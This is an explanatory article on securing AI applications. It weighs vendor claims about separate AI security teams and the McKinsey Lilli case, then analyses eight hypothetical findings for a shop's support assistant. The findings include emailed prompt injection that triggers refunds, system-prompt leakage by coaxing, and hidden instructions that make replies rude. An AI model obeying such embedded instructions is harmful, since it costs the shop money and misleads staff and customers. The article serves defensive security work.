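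Surveys of AI security incidents produce very different results. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a fifth of organisations reported an incident. Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity* (2025) puts the figure at 86% of companies deploying AI. The surveys asked different people and probably used different definitions of an incident. If one respondent counts an odd reply and another counts only stolen data, the total is a poor measure of risk.

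### Does AI security need its own team?

Cisco argues that AI applications need purpose-built security because a model can respond differently to the same input, agents act without waiting for a user, and models blur the boundary between data and code. These are real differences, but Cisco sells a product called AI Defense and promotes it at the end of its paper. Cisco also concedes that an AI application is "still fundamentally software", and most of what it recommends has a close counterpart in ordinary security work. For example, scanning model files resembles scanning software libraries, and Cisco itself compares prompt guardrails to the firewalls that filter web traffic.

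A specialised test can miss other kinds of security problems. In one case study, Cisco tried over 100 hostile prompts on DeepSeek's model, and all of them succeeded, but none could have revealed the open database that Wiz found on DeepSeek's servers.

Mandiant (2026) prefers to extend existing work. It advises companies to add prompt injection to their red teaming, the exercises in which specialists attack a company to test its defences. Mandiant sells such exercises, so this advice is in its interest too. It also stresses that attackers who use AI still rely on fundamental security gaps. Daniel Lawson, a senior vice president at Verizon Business, similarly says that established principles remain the most effective defence.

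Guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government body with no product to sell, falls between these positions. In the Centre's post, David C wants developers of these systems to learn about prompt injection and points to courses on it. The post follows an AI-specific European standard, ETSI TS 104 223, but most of the work it describes, such as limiting what tools can do and logging failed calls, is the responsibility of the people who design and run the application.

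The Lilli case divided practitioners along similar lines. Traefik's *The McKinsey Breach Was SQL Injection* (2026) says the real threat was the 95 system prompts an attacker could have rewritten. Traefik sells software that controls traffic to APIs and models. D'Angelo, whose company sells AI testing tools, nonetheless calls Lilli an application-security incident that reached an AI system. Rai agrees about the cause but considers the writable prompts a new class of risk.

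Rai's position is the most convincing. A database engineer could have repaired Lilli without knowing anything about language models, but might have rated the table of prompts as less sensitive than the table of client files. Assessing the risk correctly required knowing that changing a few rows of prompts could alter the advice given to everyone at the firm.

Most companies would probably do better to put a few people who understand models into their ordinary security team. A separate AI team would likely be responsible for the model while another team handled the database and the web page, so both could miss attacks that depend on how those parts work together. A company that trains its own models or runs hundreds of agents may have enough specialised work for a separate team, but it would still need one person to be responsible for each finding. This recommendation is not based on a comparison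 of companies organised in different ways, which would be better evidence than any vendor's advice.

### Eight findings from the shop's support assistant

Suppose testers examine the online shop's support assistant and report eight problems. Some details differ from the earlier design because the developers made mistakes when they built it.

| Finding | Cause | Precondition | Worst outcome | Fix | Remaining risk |
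|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order lookup doesn't check who owns an order | Conventional | Someone guesses an order number | Strangers read any customer's address and purchases | Check ownership in the lookup code | Very little, if every route to the orders has the check |
| An email triggers a refund that staff would refuse | Model-specific: prompt injection | Someone emails the shop | Repeated refunds of up to £50 | No complete fix; limit totals in code or require approval | Some wrongful refunds within the limit |
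| A script in a reply runs in a staff member's browser | Mixed | The model writes the script and the page doesn't sanitise it | An attacker acts with the staff member's login | Sanitise replies as the page displays them | Replies can still mislead staff |
| A reply quotes another customer's complaint | Conventional: the search ignores permissions | A customer asks about a similar problem | Private details reach a stranger | Search only what this customer may see | Staff may file a note under the wrong customer |
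| The system prompt leaks | Model-specific | A user coaxes the model | Almost none, unless the prompt contains a password | Move secrets and limits into code | Outsiders can read the instructions |
| The assistant writes a rude reply | Model-specific | None | A complaint or an embarrassing screenshot | No complete fix; improve the instructions and check replies | Occasional rudeness |
| The assistant invents a returns policy | Model-specific | A customer asks something the documents don't cover | The shop has to honour a promise it never meant to make | No complete fix; have code insert the official policy | Errors elsewhere in the reply |
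| The web page contains the key to the model provider | Conventional | Someone views the page's source | Strangers run up a large bill | Cancel the key and keep the new one on the server | Another leak, with losses up to the spending limit |

The order lookup should come first, and it is also the finding a team is most likely to misclassify. A tester would probably discover it by asking the assistant about order 4822 and getting a stranger's address, and might then report that the AI reveals private data. The obvious response is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to discuss only the customer's own orders. When the tester repeats the question, the model refuses and the team closes the report, but the next person to phrase the question differently still gets the address.

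A perfectly obedient model would have looked up order 4822 too, because nothing in its original instructions forbade it. The flaw is in the query, and the repair is to add a second condition:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The application has to supply the customer's identity from a login or another check the customer has passed. If the model supplied it, an attacker could ask the model to supply someone else's. An email's sender address isn't good enough either, because senders can forge it.

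The shop should keep the refund finding open even after adding the limits, with a named owner and an estimate of the possible loss. If refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, a stranger who triggers one gains nothing, and the shop mainly has to worry about customers cheating on their own purchases. The owner should review the finding whenever the shop raises the £50 limit or gives the assistant another tool.

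Whoever manages customer service can normally handle a rude reply from an email assistant, since the reply exposes no data and moves no money. However, the security team should first read the email the assistant was answering. If it contained a hidden instruction to be rude, its sender can influence what the model does, and someone should test whether a hidden instruction can also make the assistant use its refund tool.
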